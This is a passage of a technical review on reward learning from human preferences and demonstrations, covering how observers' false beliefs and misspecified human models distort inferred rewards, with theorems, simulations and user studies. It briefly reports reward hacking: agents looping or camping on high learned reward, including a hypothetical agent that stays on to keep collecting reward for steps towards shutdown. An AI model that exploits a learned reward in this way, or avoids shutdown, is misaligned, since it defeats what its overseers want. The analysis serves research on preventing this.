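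Learned scores are rarely exact, however. If the scores around some loop add up to more than zero, an agent that treats them as reward will repeat the loop forever instead of finishing. In 1,080 runs on small grids with simulated preferences, the researchers compared such an agent with one that takes the highest-scoring action. The two performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which would do better from the sign of the best loop's total and whether the task was one the agent should finish.

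### Which tasks are vulnerable

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make their example fragile. The first is that some state has a high reward, but the agent can't visit it often. The second is that another state has a high value and a reward well below average, and the agent can visit it without limit. The treasure corridor has both properties if the episode ends at the treasure. A robot rewarded with each square's value would pace beside the treasure and never take it.

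The extended version proves Theorem 2 for any value function, including a mistaken one. Suppose the observer thinks the corridor wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. The leftmost square then seems to the observer to be one step from the treasure, and the learner gives it as much reward as the square that really is one step away. The robot could stay at the wrong end of the corridor and collect as much learned reward.

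A possible case in a trained system comes from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. In a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, agents trained on a reward learned from people climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues note that in one video the learned reward is high while the agent climbs, which fits their explanation. They do not apply this explanation to every similar failure. In Private Eye, an agent paces below a suspect's window and sometimes jumps and misses, and they attribute at least the jumping to a learned reward for nearly catching the suspect.

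Their other examples are hypothetical. In one, a person wants an agent to shut itself down, and the learner rewards each step towards shutdown. The agent can then earn more reward by staying on and repeating those steps.

The proofs are far from covering real systems. Theorem 1 covers only the three-state task, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to later work. They also expect their definition of conflation to be too strict in practice, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. When clips are longer than one move, the learner recovers some blend of the two. They expect severe failures there as well, but Theorem 3 covers only single moves. The proofs also assume unlimited data. An observer who prefers one clip by 100 points will practically never choose the other, so a finite set of answers would show only that the gap is large.

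### Learning what the observer expects

Marklund and Van Roy's remedy is to fit two functions to the same choices, one for reward and one for the observer's expectations. The learner can separate them because reward counts at every step of a clip, while the expectation counts only at the end. If two clips end on the same square, the expectations cancel and the choice depends on reward alone. In the corridor with the mistaken observer, the learner can attribute the left end's appeal to the observer's expectations and still assign the reward to the treasure.

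Their main theorem gives conditions under which this works. Some reward function must represent what the observer wants over the long run, and the observer must prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine after it. That imagined future can rest on false beliefs about the dynamics or about how the agent will act. However, its long-run course must not depend on where the clip ended, so the observer can't believe that a single move permanently determines what happens. Under these conditions, any pair of functions that fits all the observer's preferences between clips includes a reward function that captures what they want.

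This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour fits every possible reward, because their algorithm could pair a reward with any planner, while Marklund and Van Roy fix the rule that turns rewards and expectations into choices. They also note that their observers judge outcomes as well as actions, so a choice gives some information about whether the clip achieved what the person wanted.

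In a simulation, two observers both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5-by-5 grid and stay there. One knew that the walls were solid, and the other thought the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. They chose differently between clips of the robot, but the learner recovered the same reward from each observer's choices. The researchers made the task harder by removing every pair of clips that ended on the same square, and the learner then needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger expectations slowed learning considerably, and using only pairs that ended on the same square sped it up.

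The simulated observers followed the rule that the learner assumed, but real people may not. Marklund and Van Roy work out what would happen, with unlimited data, if people followed a different rule. A learner built for bootstrapped return also handles people who judge by partial return, since it can set all their expectations to zero. If people judge by regret, it succeeds when their beliefs about the dynamics are correct. When those beliefs are false, it fails, and so do learners built for partial return or regret. Fitting people's expectations is therefore the safest of the three choices, but it removes the effect of false beliefs only if those beliefs affect judgments through what people expect to happen after the clip ends.

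### Expecting too much or too little of the agent

What happens after a clip depends on the agent as well as the ground. An observer who knows that the ledge is firm may still doubt that the robot can walk along it. Dandekar and colleagues call such an ability belief an agent capability belief, and found in a driving study that people's preferences shift with it. Their belief-based preference model keeps the Boltzmann formula but replaces each clip's partial return with the discounted sum of its actions' advantages. An action's advantage is the expected return from taking that action and then following a certain policy, minus the expected return from following that policy all along. The policy is the one the observer imagines the agent will follow after training, whereas the regret model uses the best possible policy.

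Dandekar and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a safe action, which leads to a return of 0, and a risky one, which leads to a state where the agent will either win or lose. Suppose a win gives a reward of 1 and a loss gives −1. The observer sees only the opening action, and neither clip contains any reward, so the partial return model predicts that the observer is equally likely to prefer either action. An observer who expects the agent to win 70% of the time values the risky action at 0.4 and prefers it. If the trained agent wins only 40% of the time, following that preference gives an average return of −0.2, which is worse than the safe action. An observer who wrongly expects the agent to lose more often than it wins makes the opposite mistake and prefers the safe action, so the agent gets 0 when the risky action would have given a higher average return.

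Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal observer belief as one that produces the answers that train the best agent, given a fixed set of clips. The observer should assume that the agent will play perfectly if the clips are unlimited, the answers are free of noise and the agent can learn any policy. Otherwise, that assumption can lead to a worse agent.

Their theorem limits how much return a wrong belief can cost. Let δ be the difference between the observer's estimate of one action's expected return in one state and the ideal estimate, and let γ be the discount factor. Then

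return after training ≥ best achievable return − δ/(1 − γ)

With δ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 10 points. An error of δ can change the agent's choice in that state only if the two actions differ in value by less than δ, so the agent loses less than δ per visit. Multiplying by 1/(1 − γ) covers the worst case, in which the agent is in that state at every step.

The theorem assumes a finite number of pairs of one-move clips, with no random error in the answers. It also assumes that the agent stores a separate choice for each state and follows every preference exactly, and that the observer's estimate is wrong for only one action in one state.

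The proof also assumes, though the theorem doesn't state it, that the ideal belief correctly predicts what the best trained agent will earn. The definition requires only that the belief lead to the right answers. In the safe-or-risky task, suppose the observer also compares winning with losing, so the agent learns always to win. An observer who expects 51% wins gives the same answers as one who expects 100%, so both beliefs count as ideal. An observer who expects 49% has almost the same belief as one who expects 51%, but prefers the safe action. With γ = 0.9, δ is only 0.036 and the formula gives a maximum loss of 0.36, yet the agent loses the whole discounted prize of 0.9. The theorem holds if the definition also requires the ideal belief to be accurate.

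Dandekar and colleagues then extend the bound to several errors by replacing δ with the largest of them. They argue in the appendix that the worst case is an agent stuck in the state with the largest error, but this overlooks two errors of opposite sign in the same state. Suppose one action is worth 10 and another 8.5, and the observer values the better one 1 point too low and the worse one 1 point too high. The observer then values them at 9 and 9.5 and prefers the worse action, which loses 1.5. If the agent faces this choice once, at the start, and γ is 0.2, the published bound on the loss is only 1.25, because the largest error is 1. Two errors of size δ can reverse a gap of almost 2δ, so a safe bound is 2δ/(1 − γ). Even with this correction, a small error about ability, measured against an accurate belief, can cause only a limited loss.

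The effect of the observer's beliefs about the agent's ability also depends on how the learner uses the answers. Dandekar and colleagues' theorem describes an agent that takes the preferred action in each state. Marklund and Van Roy prove that a learner can instead treat the advantages as rewards and plan ahead, which ranks policies correctly even if the observer imagined the wrong policy. In the safe-or-risky task without discounting, an observer who expects 30% wins scores the risky action 0.4 below the safe one. They score a win at 1.4, because it exceeds their expectations, and a loss at −0.6. An agent that reliably wins adds −0.4 and 1.4 to get 1, its true return, so it takes the risky action. An agent that wins 40% of the time gets −0.2, also its true return, so it takes the safe action. The result requires unlimited comparisons, including some from the risky state, and an observer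 who is right about the dynamics.

### A simulated agent with unsteady steps

Dandekar and colleagues tested mistaken beliefs about an agent's ability on a 7-by-7 grid. The agent starts in the bottom right corner and receives a reward of 200 for reaching the top right corner. Two cliff squares lie between them on the same edge, each with a penalty of 200, and every other move has a penalty of 1. The agent moves at random a fixed share of the time, so the quickest route is dangerous when that share is high. The simulated observer assumes some level of this noise and expects the agent to do as well as that noise allows. The researchers generated preferences over 100 random runs and trained the agent with contrastive preference learning, which learns a policy from preferences without first fitting a reward function. The table gives the average return after training.

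| Noise the observer assumes | True noise 0 | True noise 0.1 | True noise 0.3 | True noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

An accurate belief gives the best result when the true noise is 0, 0.3 or 0.5. At 0.3 it does slightly better than assuming a perfect agent, and the 95% confidence intervals just overlap. At 0.5 the difference is clearer. Dandekar and colleagues explain that observers who assume too little noise teach the agent to walk near the cliffs, where it often falls.

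When the true noise is 0.1, however, the observer who assumes a perfect agent produces a return of 3.11, more than twice the 1.47 from the observer who correctly assumes 0.1. The confidence intervals are far apart, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A smaller error in the assumed noise doesn't always help either. For an agent with no noise, assuming 0.5 works about as well as assuming 0.1, and for an agent with noise of 0.5, assuming 0.1 is worse than assuming no noise.

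Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief by its results, so the 0.1 column is consistent with their definition. But it is evidence against the simpler advice that observers should always know how reliable the agent is. In this grid, telling an observer the truth about a slightly unreliable agent would have made the trained agent worse.

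## How large the error becomes when the learner's model of people is wrong

In that grid, a larger error in the observer's belief didn't always do more damage. The learner's model of people is never exactly right, so a similar question is whether a slightly wrong model produces only a slightly wrong reward.

How large the error becomes depends on what counts as a slightly wrong model. In the cliff example, if the observer's estimate of the chance of a fall rises from 0 to 3%, the inferred reward per step rises from −1 to about −0.2, and the shortest path is still best for the agent. A further rise to 4% increases the reward by only a third as much, to +0.06, but the longest path is now best.

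Most work on this question concerns people who demonstrate a task rather than watch one. In this work, the true reward is the one the demonstrator is pursuing, whether their own or one researchers assigned.

### When a small error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan's *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* measures the error in the learner's model by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the person's real behaviour. The divergence is zero when the model gives every action its true probability, and it grows as the predictions get worse. The paper measures the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred parameters and the true ones.

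Their first theorem shows that for any task with continuous actions, any model and any set of recorded actions, there is a possible person whom the model describes almost perfectly but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. This person wants low numbers but has a bias toward a tiny range next to 1, and picks from it a billion times more often than the model predicts. If the range is a trillionth wide, the person still picks from it less than once in a thousand choices, so the model is nearly right. But if the only recorded choice comes from that range, the learner concludes that the person wants high numbers.

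According to the theorem, the squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two possible rewards. This can't hold if the inferred value is in the middle of its range, because the true value is then at most half the range away, and the squared error is at most a quarter of that largest squared distance. The construction in the proof guarantees only a quarter, which is still a large error. Hong and colleagues consider a person with the bias it requires unlikely in practice, since the bias has to affect exactly the recorded actions and no others.

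Their second theorem excludes people like this by assuming strong log-concavity. If one plots the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameter, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as some constant c requires. Then, on average,

squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence

With unlimited data, the learner infers the reward that makes its model fit the person's actions best. No model can predict those actions better than the person's own action probabilities do. With the true reward, the learner's model falls short of that limit by exactly the KL divergence, so the inferred reward can fit better than the true reward by at most that amount. Because of the curvature, a reward at distance d from the inferred one fits worse by at least (c/2)d². The distance between the true and inferred rewards is therefore at most √(2 × KL divergence / c).

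Under log-concavity, an action can't become less attractive as the reward parameter rises and then become attractive again. But ordinary planning can produce this pattern. In an example from Hong and colleagues, which uses a grid of nine squares, going up is the best move if the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

They also prove that the divergence is at most proportional to the person's error about the dynamics, with a multiplier of 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward)/(1 − γ)². In their test grids, which have five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, the multiplier is 75,000. This is so large that the bound guarantees almost nothing when the person's beliefs are off by a percentage point.

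In simulations, the error was much smaller than the bound allows. Each of three grids contained lava, a distant goal and a nearer stopping point worth 1, and moves went astray 30% of the time. The learner had to infer the value of the goal, which was 3. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated the risk of going astray, and others cared too little about later rewards. In both cases, a small divergence came with a small error in the inferred reward. The same was true in a version of Lunar Lander where the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad, both for demonstrators who misjudged the thrusters and for those still learning to fly.

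Hong and colleagues also collected flights from 10 people and trained a policy to imitate them. The people generally failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then gave the learner a series of models that mixed a near-perfect pilot with the imitation, and the error in the reward fell as the share of the imitation grew. By design, the series led straight to the correct model, and the learner had only one number to infer. The result shows that improving a model in the right direction helps, but not that every small error is harmless.

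### Why other proofs are more pessimistic

Skalse and Abate (2022) set a stricter standard in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They call a model robust to some kind of error only if, with unlimited data, the inferred reward always has the same best policies as the demonstrator's true reward. An even stricter version requires the two rewards to rank all policies in the same order.

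The Boltzmann model does well by the first standard, because the learner gets the best policies right as long as the person takes the best actions most often in every state and every other action at least occasionally. By the second standard, the model tolerates only a wrong value of β. None of the usual models tolerates a wrong assumption about the dynamics or the discount factor by either standard. Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct assumption would still lead to similar policies, but left the question for later work.

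In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when the rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner is even slightly wrong about the dynamics or the discount factor, nothing can guarantee that the reward it learns will be less than 0.5 from the true one.

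They illustrate this with a person who believes the ground is slippery when it is firm. This person thinks that a move to the right ends up straight to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability, and that other moves slip in the same way. The following two rewards fit their description:

| Movement | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 3 | −3 |
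| Diagonally right | 0 | 3 |
| Straight left | −3 | 3 |
| Diagonally left | 0 | −3 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

Under both rewards, the person expects an average reward of 1 for moving right, −1 for moving left, and 0 for moving up or down, so they behave the same way under either. On firm ground, the first reward favours moving right and the second favours moving left. The two rewards are a distance of 1 apart, so any reward the learner infers is at least 0.5 away from one of them.

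A milder false belief causes the same problem, but only with more extreme rewards. If the person expects to slip once in a hundred moves, the second reward must give about 200 for a diagonal slip to offset a loss of 1 on a straight move. On firm ground these slips never happen. The theorem covers every possible reward, so one such pair is enough to break the guarantee. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, provided the restricted set still includes the true reward.

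They also criticise Hong and colleagues' measure of distance. Two rewards with very small values can be close together and still rank policies in opposite orders, as happens on either side of zero in the cliff example. Multiplying a reward by 100 moves it far from the original without changing the order. The linear bound also assumes that a single reward fits the data best, which is often false. Hong and colleagues admit both limitations. They chose not to measure performance because, without knowing where the agent will be used, nobody can rule out an environment that magnifies a small difference between rewards.

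Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, do measure performance, in one known environment. An expert demonstrates in one place, and the learner acts in another with different dynamics but the same true reward. The learner tries to spend the same share of its time in each state as the expert did. Compared with learning from an expert in its own environment, it loses at most

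γ × (largest reward)/(1 − γ)² × D

where D is the largest total difference between the two sets of transition probabilities for any one action.

In their example, the expert tries to reach a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, but with probability ε lands in one that gives −1 per step forever. In the learner's environment, the same action never fails. To match the expert's behavior, the learner deliberately goes to the bad state with probability ε. If ε is 0.1 and γ is 0.9, its expected return is 7.2 instead of 9. The loss is proportional to the mismatch, as in the bound, but the bound allows a loss of 18, which is the difference between the best and worst outcomes.

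Viano and colleagues reduce the loss by training the learner against an opponent that sometimes takes control and makes the worst possible move. In the three-state example, the right amount of interference eliminates the loss. In grid tests, this method outperformed the standard one when the mismatch was large, and sometimes did slightly worse when the mismatch was small.

These results are compatible because a learner can copy what an expert achieved without knowing why the expert wanted it. Viano and colleagues attach rewards only to states, which excludes the rewards for slipping in Skalse and Abate's example. Their expert has a different environment but no false beliefs. Their bound is of little use when an agent maximises the inferred reward instead of matching what an expert achieved. In Marklund and colleagues' three-state task from 2026, a learned reward that was 98% correct could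 still make the worst policy look best.

### Assuming the wrong kind of mistake

Worst-case proofs don't show what happens with ordinary human biases. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with several known biases and compared a learner that knew the bias with one that assumed the Boltzmann model (β = 10). The wrong model caused far more error than the biases themselves. In some cases the learner would have done better to ignore the person's behaviour and keep its initial guess.

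One of their examples is a 5-by-5 grid of ice with some holes and two prizes, one at the top and one at the bottom. A person who plans at most four moves ahead sees only the bottom prize and heads for it. Someone who could see both would do this only if the bottom prize were not worth much less. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model therefore concludes that the prizes are similar in value, even if the top one is worth far more.

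When the learner knows about the short-sightedness, it can learn more from this person than from a perfect planner. In another example on the same kind of grid, a perfect planner makes a detour to the larger prize whether the smaller one is worth 0 or 1. A person who plans five moves ahead takes the smaller prize only if it is worth 1, which reveals its value. Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated driving task with four possible rewards. The learner typically gave the true reward a probability of 25%, no better than a guess, after watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead, and 50% after watching one who planned three steps ahead.

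The learner doesn't need to know the bias exactly. In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength still gave better results than the Boltzmann model.

Some of the damage comes from overconfidence, which a better value of β can reduce. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, explain why setting β too high is worse than setting it too low. Suppose a person picks an option worth 2 points less than the best one. The Boltzmann model gives this choice a probability of at most 14% if β is 1, and about two in a billion if β is 10. With the higher value, a single slip makes the learner nearly rule out the true reward.

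Ghosal and colleagues fitted β using feedback on four known rewards, then used it to learn an unknown one. For simulated people who were short-sighted, or who cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience, the fitted value led to better agents than the default of 1. But these agents often did much worse than agents whose learner knew the exact bias. For people who were too optimistic or pessimistic about their luck, fitting β didn't help. A close fit also didn't guarantee success, because the behaviour of extremely short-sighted people fitted nearly every reward equally well.

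In a study with seven real users, fitting β helped with demonstrations, which were difficult because the controls were slippery. It made little difference to comparisons, which the users answered almost perfectly. The method requires people who know what reward they are supposed to pursue and are willing to pursue it.

### Options the person never had

A learner can also be wrong about what the person could have chosen. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020), a shopper notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper packet concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

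Freedman and colleagues tested this with simulated demonstrators on four grids with lava and a goal worth 2. They compared agents whose learner had the wrong list of options with agents whose learner had the right one. Each row of the table covers 24 cases, and a negative loss means the wrong list helped.

| Was the best option available to the person? | The learner's mistake | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
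| Yes | Leaves out real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options the person lacked | −0.04 |
| Yes | Both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options the person lacked | 0.228 |
| No | Both | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so the mistake often made no difference to the agent's behaviour. The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the real list with the assumed one turns every loss into an equal gain if the person would choose the same option from either list.

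The high average in the last row comes from a few very large losses, the worst of which was 24.7 points. In one case, the person had only two bad routes and picked the one with slightly less lava. The learner's list of options wrongly included shorter routes with less lava, so it inferred that the person wanted a long walk through lava. Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the learner a generous list of options, because the worst errors occur when the list also leaves out options the person had.

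The risk of error is greater with corrections, reactions and silence than when an observer compares two clips on a screen, where the options are clear. For example, a learner that treats silence as approval will misjudge a visitor who doesn't know the robot has a stop button.

### Random and systematic error

Random error makes an observer's choices less consistent, but the observer still picks the better option more often than not. Suppose one clip is one point better than another. With β = 1, the observer picks the better clip 73% of the time, and about 15 answers are enough to put its share of the choices two standard errors above an even split. With β = 0.1, the observer picks it only 52.5% of the time, and reaching the same conclusion with the same confidence takes about 1,600 answers.

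Extra answers don't correct a systematic error such as the fear of the ledge. Skalse and Abate's 2022 results show the same distinction for demonstrations. With unlimited data, a learner that assumes the wrong β still ranks policies correctly, but if a false belief usually makes the person choose a worse action, the learner identifies the wrong policy as best.

Random error can still distort the size of preferences. Suppose an observer answers half the questions at random and follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1 on the rest. A learner that doesn't allow for the random answers estimates a true difference of 6 points as 1.1 and one of 1 point as 0.47. It would then rank three 1-point improvements above one 6-point improvement, although the 6-point improvement is worth twice as much. Christiano and colleagues allow for random answers, which reduces this problem if the assumed rate is about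 right.

The size of the error also depends on whether different people make the same mistake. If one observer thinks the robot is clumsy and another thinks it is flawless, their errors partly cancel when the learner combines their answers, but shared errors don't. Hong and colleagues' pilots tended to misjudge gravity in the same direction, and Gong and Zhang's participants formed similar expectations from a robot's appearance.

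The predictions therefore differ for observers who are unpaid, uninformed or inexperienced. Lack of pay should mostly cause random error, unless the observers' own goals bias their answers in one direction. Collecting more answers or lowering β can partly correct random error. If observers skip questions that bore them, the learner also gets little information about the dull parts of the task.

Lack of information should mostly cause systematic error, because uninformed observers all leave out the same penalty, no matter how many there are or how carefully they answer. Observers may also not know which responses they can choose from, and this leads to the errors that Freedman and colleagues studied.

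Inexperience should cause both random and systematic error. Beginners' clumsiness and hesitation add random error, which should shrink with practice, but the false beliefs they share will shift the inferred reward unless experience corrects them.

Asking an observer the same question twice can help distinguish random error from a stable false belief. Random error makes people contradict themselves, while an observer with a stable false belief gives the same wrong answer again. High agreement between repeated answers therefore can't show that the answers are right.

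## Experiments that change what observers believe or know

An experiment can show whether a belief lies behind someone's answer, but asking the same question twice can't. Researchers can change the beliefs of a random half of their participants while keeping everyone's goal the same. If the two halves then give different feedback, feedback depends on belief as well as on preference. The proofs and simulations so far assume this, and Gong and Zhang's small study of coffee robots supports it.

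### Telling people that the ground is slippery

Shaheen and colleagues ran such an experiment with 211 people, who helped the elf plan its way to the cookie on 20 maps. The researchers set the true reward and told everyone to reach the cookie and avoid the holes. On each map, the best routes for stable and slippery ground shared their first three steps and then diverged widely, so a participant's routes showed which kind of ground they had in mind.

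The researchers first set people's beliefs with pictures. Everyone saw one landscape of dry grass and one of ice and snow, and the researchers then randomly assigned each person to play in one of them. Participants looked at two planned routes, one beside the holes and one well away from them, and rated on a five-point scale how likely the elf was to slip on each. They also drew a route of their own. These answers served as a baseline.

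Next, the researchers gave each participant one of two messages, again at random. Some read that the tiles were stable and the edges completely safe. Others read that the tiles were extremely slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. Both messages described the ground without recommending a route, so that participants wouldn't just follow a recommendation.

Participants then rated the risk again and played three games in random order, with five scored rounds of each. In the comparison game, they picked the better of two routes. In the correction game, they changed a planned route by dragging points on it. In the intervention game, they could place up to five obstacles on the elf's route, and the elf kept its path up to each obstacle and replanned from there. Feedback scored high if it favoured the best routes for slippery ground and low if it favoured the best routes for stable ground.

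The message could have changed the feedback by changing beliefs or in some other way. To separate the two, the researchers used mediation analysis:

1. They estimated how much the message changed the rated risk of the route beside the holes.
2. They estimated how much feedback varied with rated risk among people who had read the same message.
3. They multiplied the two numbers to get the indirect effect, which is the part of the message's influence that passes through belief. The rest of the influence is the direct effect.

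The table shows the effect of reading the "stable" message instead of the "slippery" one, adjusted for baseline answers. Risk ratings and feedback are in standard deviations.

| | Grass | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the message on rated risk | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Effect of rated risk on feedback | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect | −0.593 | −0.327 |
| 95% interval for the indirect effect | −0.920 to −0.292 | −0.547 to −0.149 |
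| Direct effect | −0.475 | −0.662 |

The direct and indirect effects add up to about one standard deviation in each landscape, a large change for a few sentences of text. On these estimates, belief accounts for 56% of the message's effect on grass and 33% on ice.

The total effect is the most certain result, because the researchers randomly assigned the messages. The split between direct and indirect effects is less certain, because they did not randomise the beliefs. People who read the message carefully probably reported a stronger belief and also followed the message more closely in the games than people who skimmed it. The second step would then include the effect of careful reading in the estimated effect of belief. The baseline answers help adjust for lasting differences between people, such as general caution, but not for how carefully each person read the message, because people gave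 those answers before seeing it.

The direct effect also has several possible explanations. Participants may have guessed which routes the researchers expected. The messages differed in tone, with one opening with "Relax" and the other with "BE CAREFUL!" The second may have made people care more about falls, changing what they wanted rather than what they believed. Some of the direct effect may also come from beliefs that the researchers failed to measure. One rating of one route is a crude measure of what someone thinks about a whole landscape, and errors in that rating tend to move part of belief's influence into the direct effect. Belief's true share of the total effect could therefore be higher or lower than the estimates.

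Shaheen and colleagues also conclude that the result holds equally for all three types of feedback and for both landscapes, but finding no significant differences doesn't prove that the effects are equal. The 95% interval for the difference between landscapes runs from an indirect effect 0.64 stronger on grass to one 0.10 weaker. Since the estimate for ice is 0.33, the effect on grass could be almost three times as strong. The evidence does support the weaker conclusion that a designer shouldn't expect to avoid the effects of false beliefs by asking for corrections instead of comparisons.

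The researchers never showed participants the elf carrying out a plan, so that their beliefs wouldn't change during the games. In most reward learning, though, people watch the agent act, and an observer who sees it cross the ledge safely may stop worrying. Shaheen and colleagues doubt that watching always helps. A cautious person could keep stopping the agent before it tries the ledge, and research on risk suggests that people often hold on to their beliefs when the evidence contradicts them. Feedback also changed without new evidence. On ice, it was slightly less cautious in the third game than in the first, by 0.17 standard deviations.

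The experiment involved no real ground, so participants' beliefs about it after reading the message weren't necessarily false. The results show that people's feedback depends on what they believe, whether or not it is true. The researchers also didn't fit a reward function to the feedback or train an agent on it. They could have given the "slippery" group's answers to a learner that assumed stable ground and measured how far the inferred reward was from the true one. Because they didn't, estimates of how much such a mismatch harms learning still come mainly from simulations.

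The participants' feedback responded strongly to the message, so they weren't answering at random, even though most had little experience with AI and none were paid much. Two thirds came from university pools and received course credit, and the others received $5. Neither reward depended on how well they planned. Their average age was 20, nearly all had ties to Arizona State University, and 71% had little or no familiarity with AI or reinforcement learning. However, the researchers had briefed them on the goal and excluded anyone who failed a comprehension check three times. They also didn't compare participants who received credit with those who received cash.

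The experiment also suggests that informing observers may help, since a short description of the ground was enough to change their feedback. For this to work, the designer must know what the ground is like and the observers must believe the description.

### Showing people a car that crashes

People can also judge an agent by what they have seen it do. Dandekar and colleagues collected data from 259 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group watched a simulated car obey traffic laws, avoid obstacles and overtake a slower vehicle. Another watched the car start from the same place but drift across lanes and crash into obstacles. The control group saw neither video.

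Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. In each pair, the car drove the same route for the same length of time, once quickly and once cautiously. For example, it overtook a slow car in one clip and stayed behind it in the other. The overtaking succeeded, so viewers had reason to prefer the cautious clip mainly if they doubted that the car could do it again. The researchers told participants that their answers would help to improve a self-driving car, so that they would think about how it would drive after training. The researchers gave them no reward function to follow, so participants judged by their own idea of good driving.

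People who had seen the crash had a stronger preference for cautious driving than people who had seen the competent car (p = 0.015, corrected for three pairwise comparisons). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If one person is picked at random from each group, the person who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to have given the more cautious answers than the person who saw the competent car.

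Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The p-values were 0.229 for the crash group and 0.847 for the group that saw good driving, which implies that the control group's answers lay between the two and closer to the second. People may therefore expect a car to drive fairly well unless they see it crash, but the study is too small to establish this.

These results come from a heavily filtered set of answers. As an attention check, the researchers showed people pairs of clips, one of good driving and one of the car hitting a guardrail or running a red light. They kept only the people who strongly preferred the good driving and said they were extremely confident about it. They then removed eight of the remaining 146 people at random to get three groups of 46. To reduce noise from confusion, they used only the answers given with extreme confidence, which they averaged for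 each person.

Both filters depend on answers given after watching the video. If the crash made some viewers unsure about fast driving, the confidence filter would remove different kinds of answers from each group, and the groups might no longer be comparable. The researchers report statistical tests only for the confident answers, so they don't rule this out. The attention check removed 44% of the participants, and many observers with no stake in the outcome would probably fail it too. Most participants also had years of driving experience. The result is therefore about attentive, confident people who know the task well.

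Some evidence suggests that the videos changed beliefs. After watching, participants described how well the car drove and which skills it still needed, and the researchers had the language model GPT-4 rate the safety concerns in these comments. The crash group's comments received lower ratings. But a crash can also remind people how much they dislike crashes, and they may then favour caution however well the car drives. More of the people who said they wouldn't ride in a self-driving car came from the crash group than from either of the other groups, which fits both explanations. Adding a group that watched a human driver crash could have helped to distinguish between the two.

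Dandekar and colleagues suggest that people who collect feedback tell observers in advance about an agent's known limitations, such as gaps in its training data or an unusually limited turning radius. They warn that this works only if observers understand the information, which may take technical knowledge. They also suggest alternating between feedback and training, and showing observers what the agent can currently do before each new round of questions.

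The driving study shows that a short video can change people's answers, but the researchers didn't train a car on those answers, so the study doesn't show that the change would produce a better driver. Their grid simulation supports the advice only in part, since the accurate belief wasn't always the best one. Showing observers the current agent also has a drawback early in training, when the agent may be much clumsier than it will be after training. Observers who rely on an early clip will be too cautious, although the clips should become more useful as the agent improves.

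### Teaching people the learner's formula

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to judge clips the way the learner assumes they do. The usual response to a wrong assumption about people's judgments is to give the learner a better model of people.

They used the delivery game from Knox and colleagues' study. A van earns 50 points for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep and pays a small cost for each move. The true reward was again the researchers' own, and they taught it to every participant before asking for any preferences. They then encouraged some participants to judge clips by partial return and others by regret, the shortfall from the best possible play, and compared both with a control group. They tried three methods:

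- **Showing the number.** The screen displayed each clip's partial return or regret. The researchers didn't tell people to use it.
- **Training.** People learned to calculate the quantity and practised choosing between clips, with feedback on their choices. They then made their real choices without seeing the number, in answer to a question that named the quantity.
- **Rewording the question.** The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage partial return, the researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" To encourage regret, they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

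The table shows how often people chose the clip that the target model ranks higher. The last column compares the rewards inferred from the two groups' answers. For each group, the researchers divided the answers into smaller sets, fitted a reward function to each set using the target model, and found the best policy for that reward. They then counted how often this policy's performance was more than 90% of the way from random play to perfect play.

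| Method | Target model | Control group | Influenced group | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Showing the number | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
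| Rewording | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| Rewording | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |

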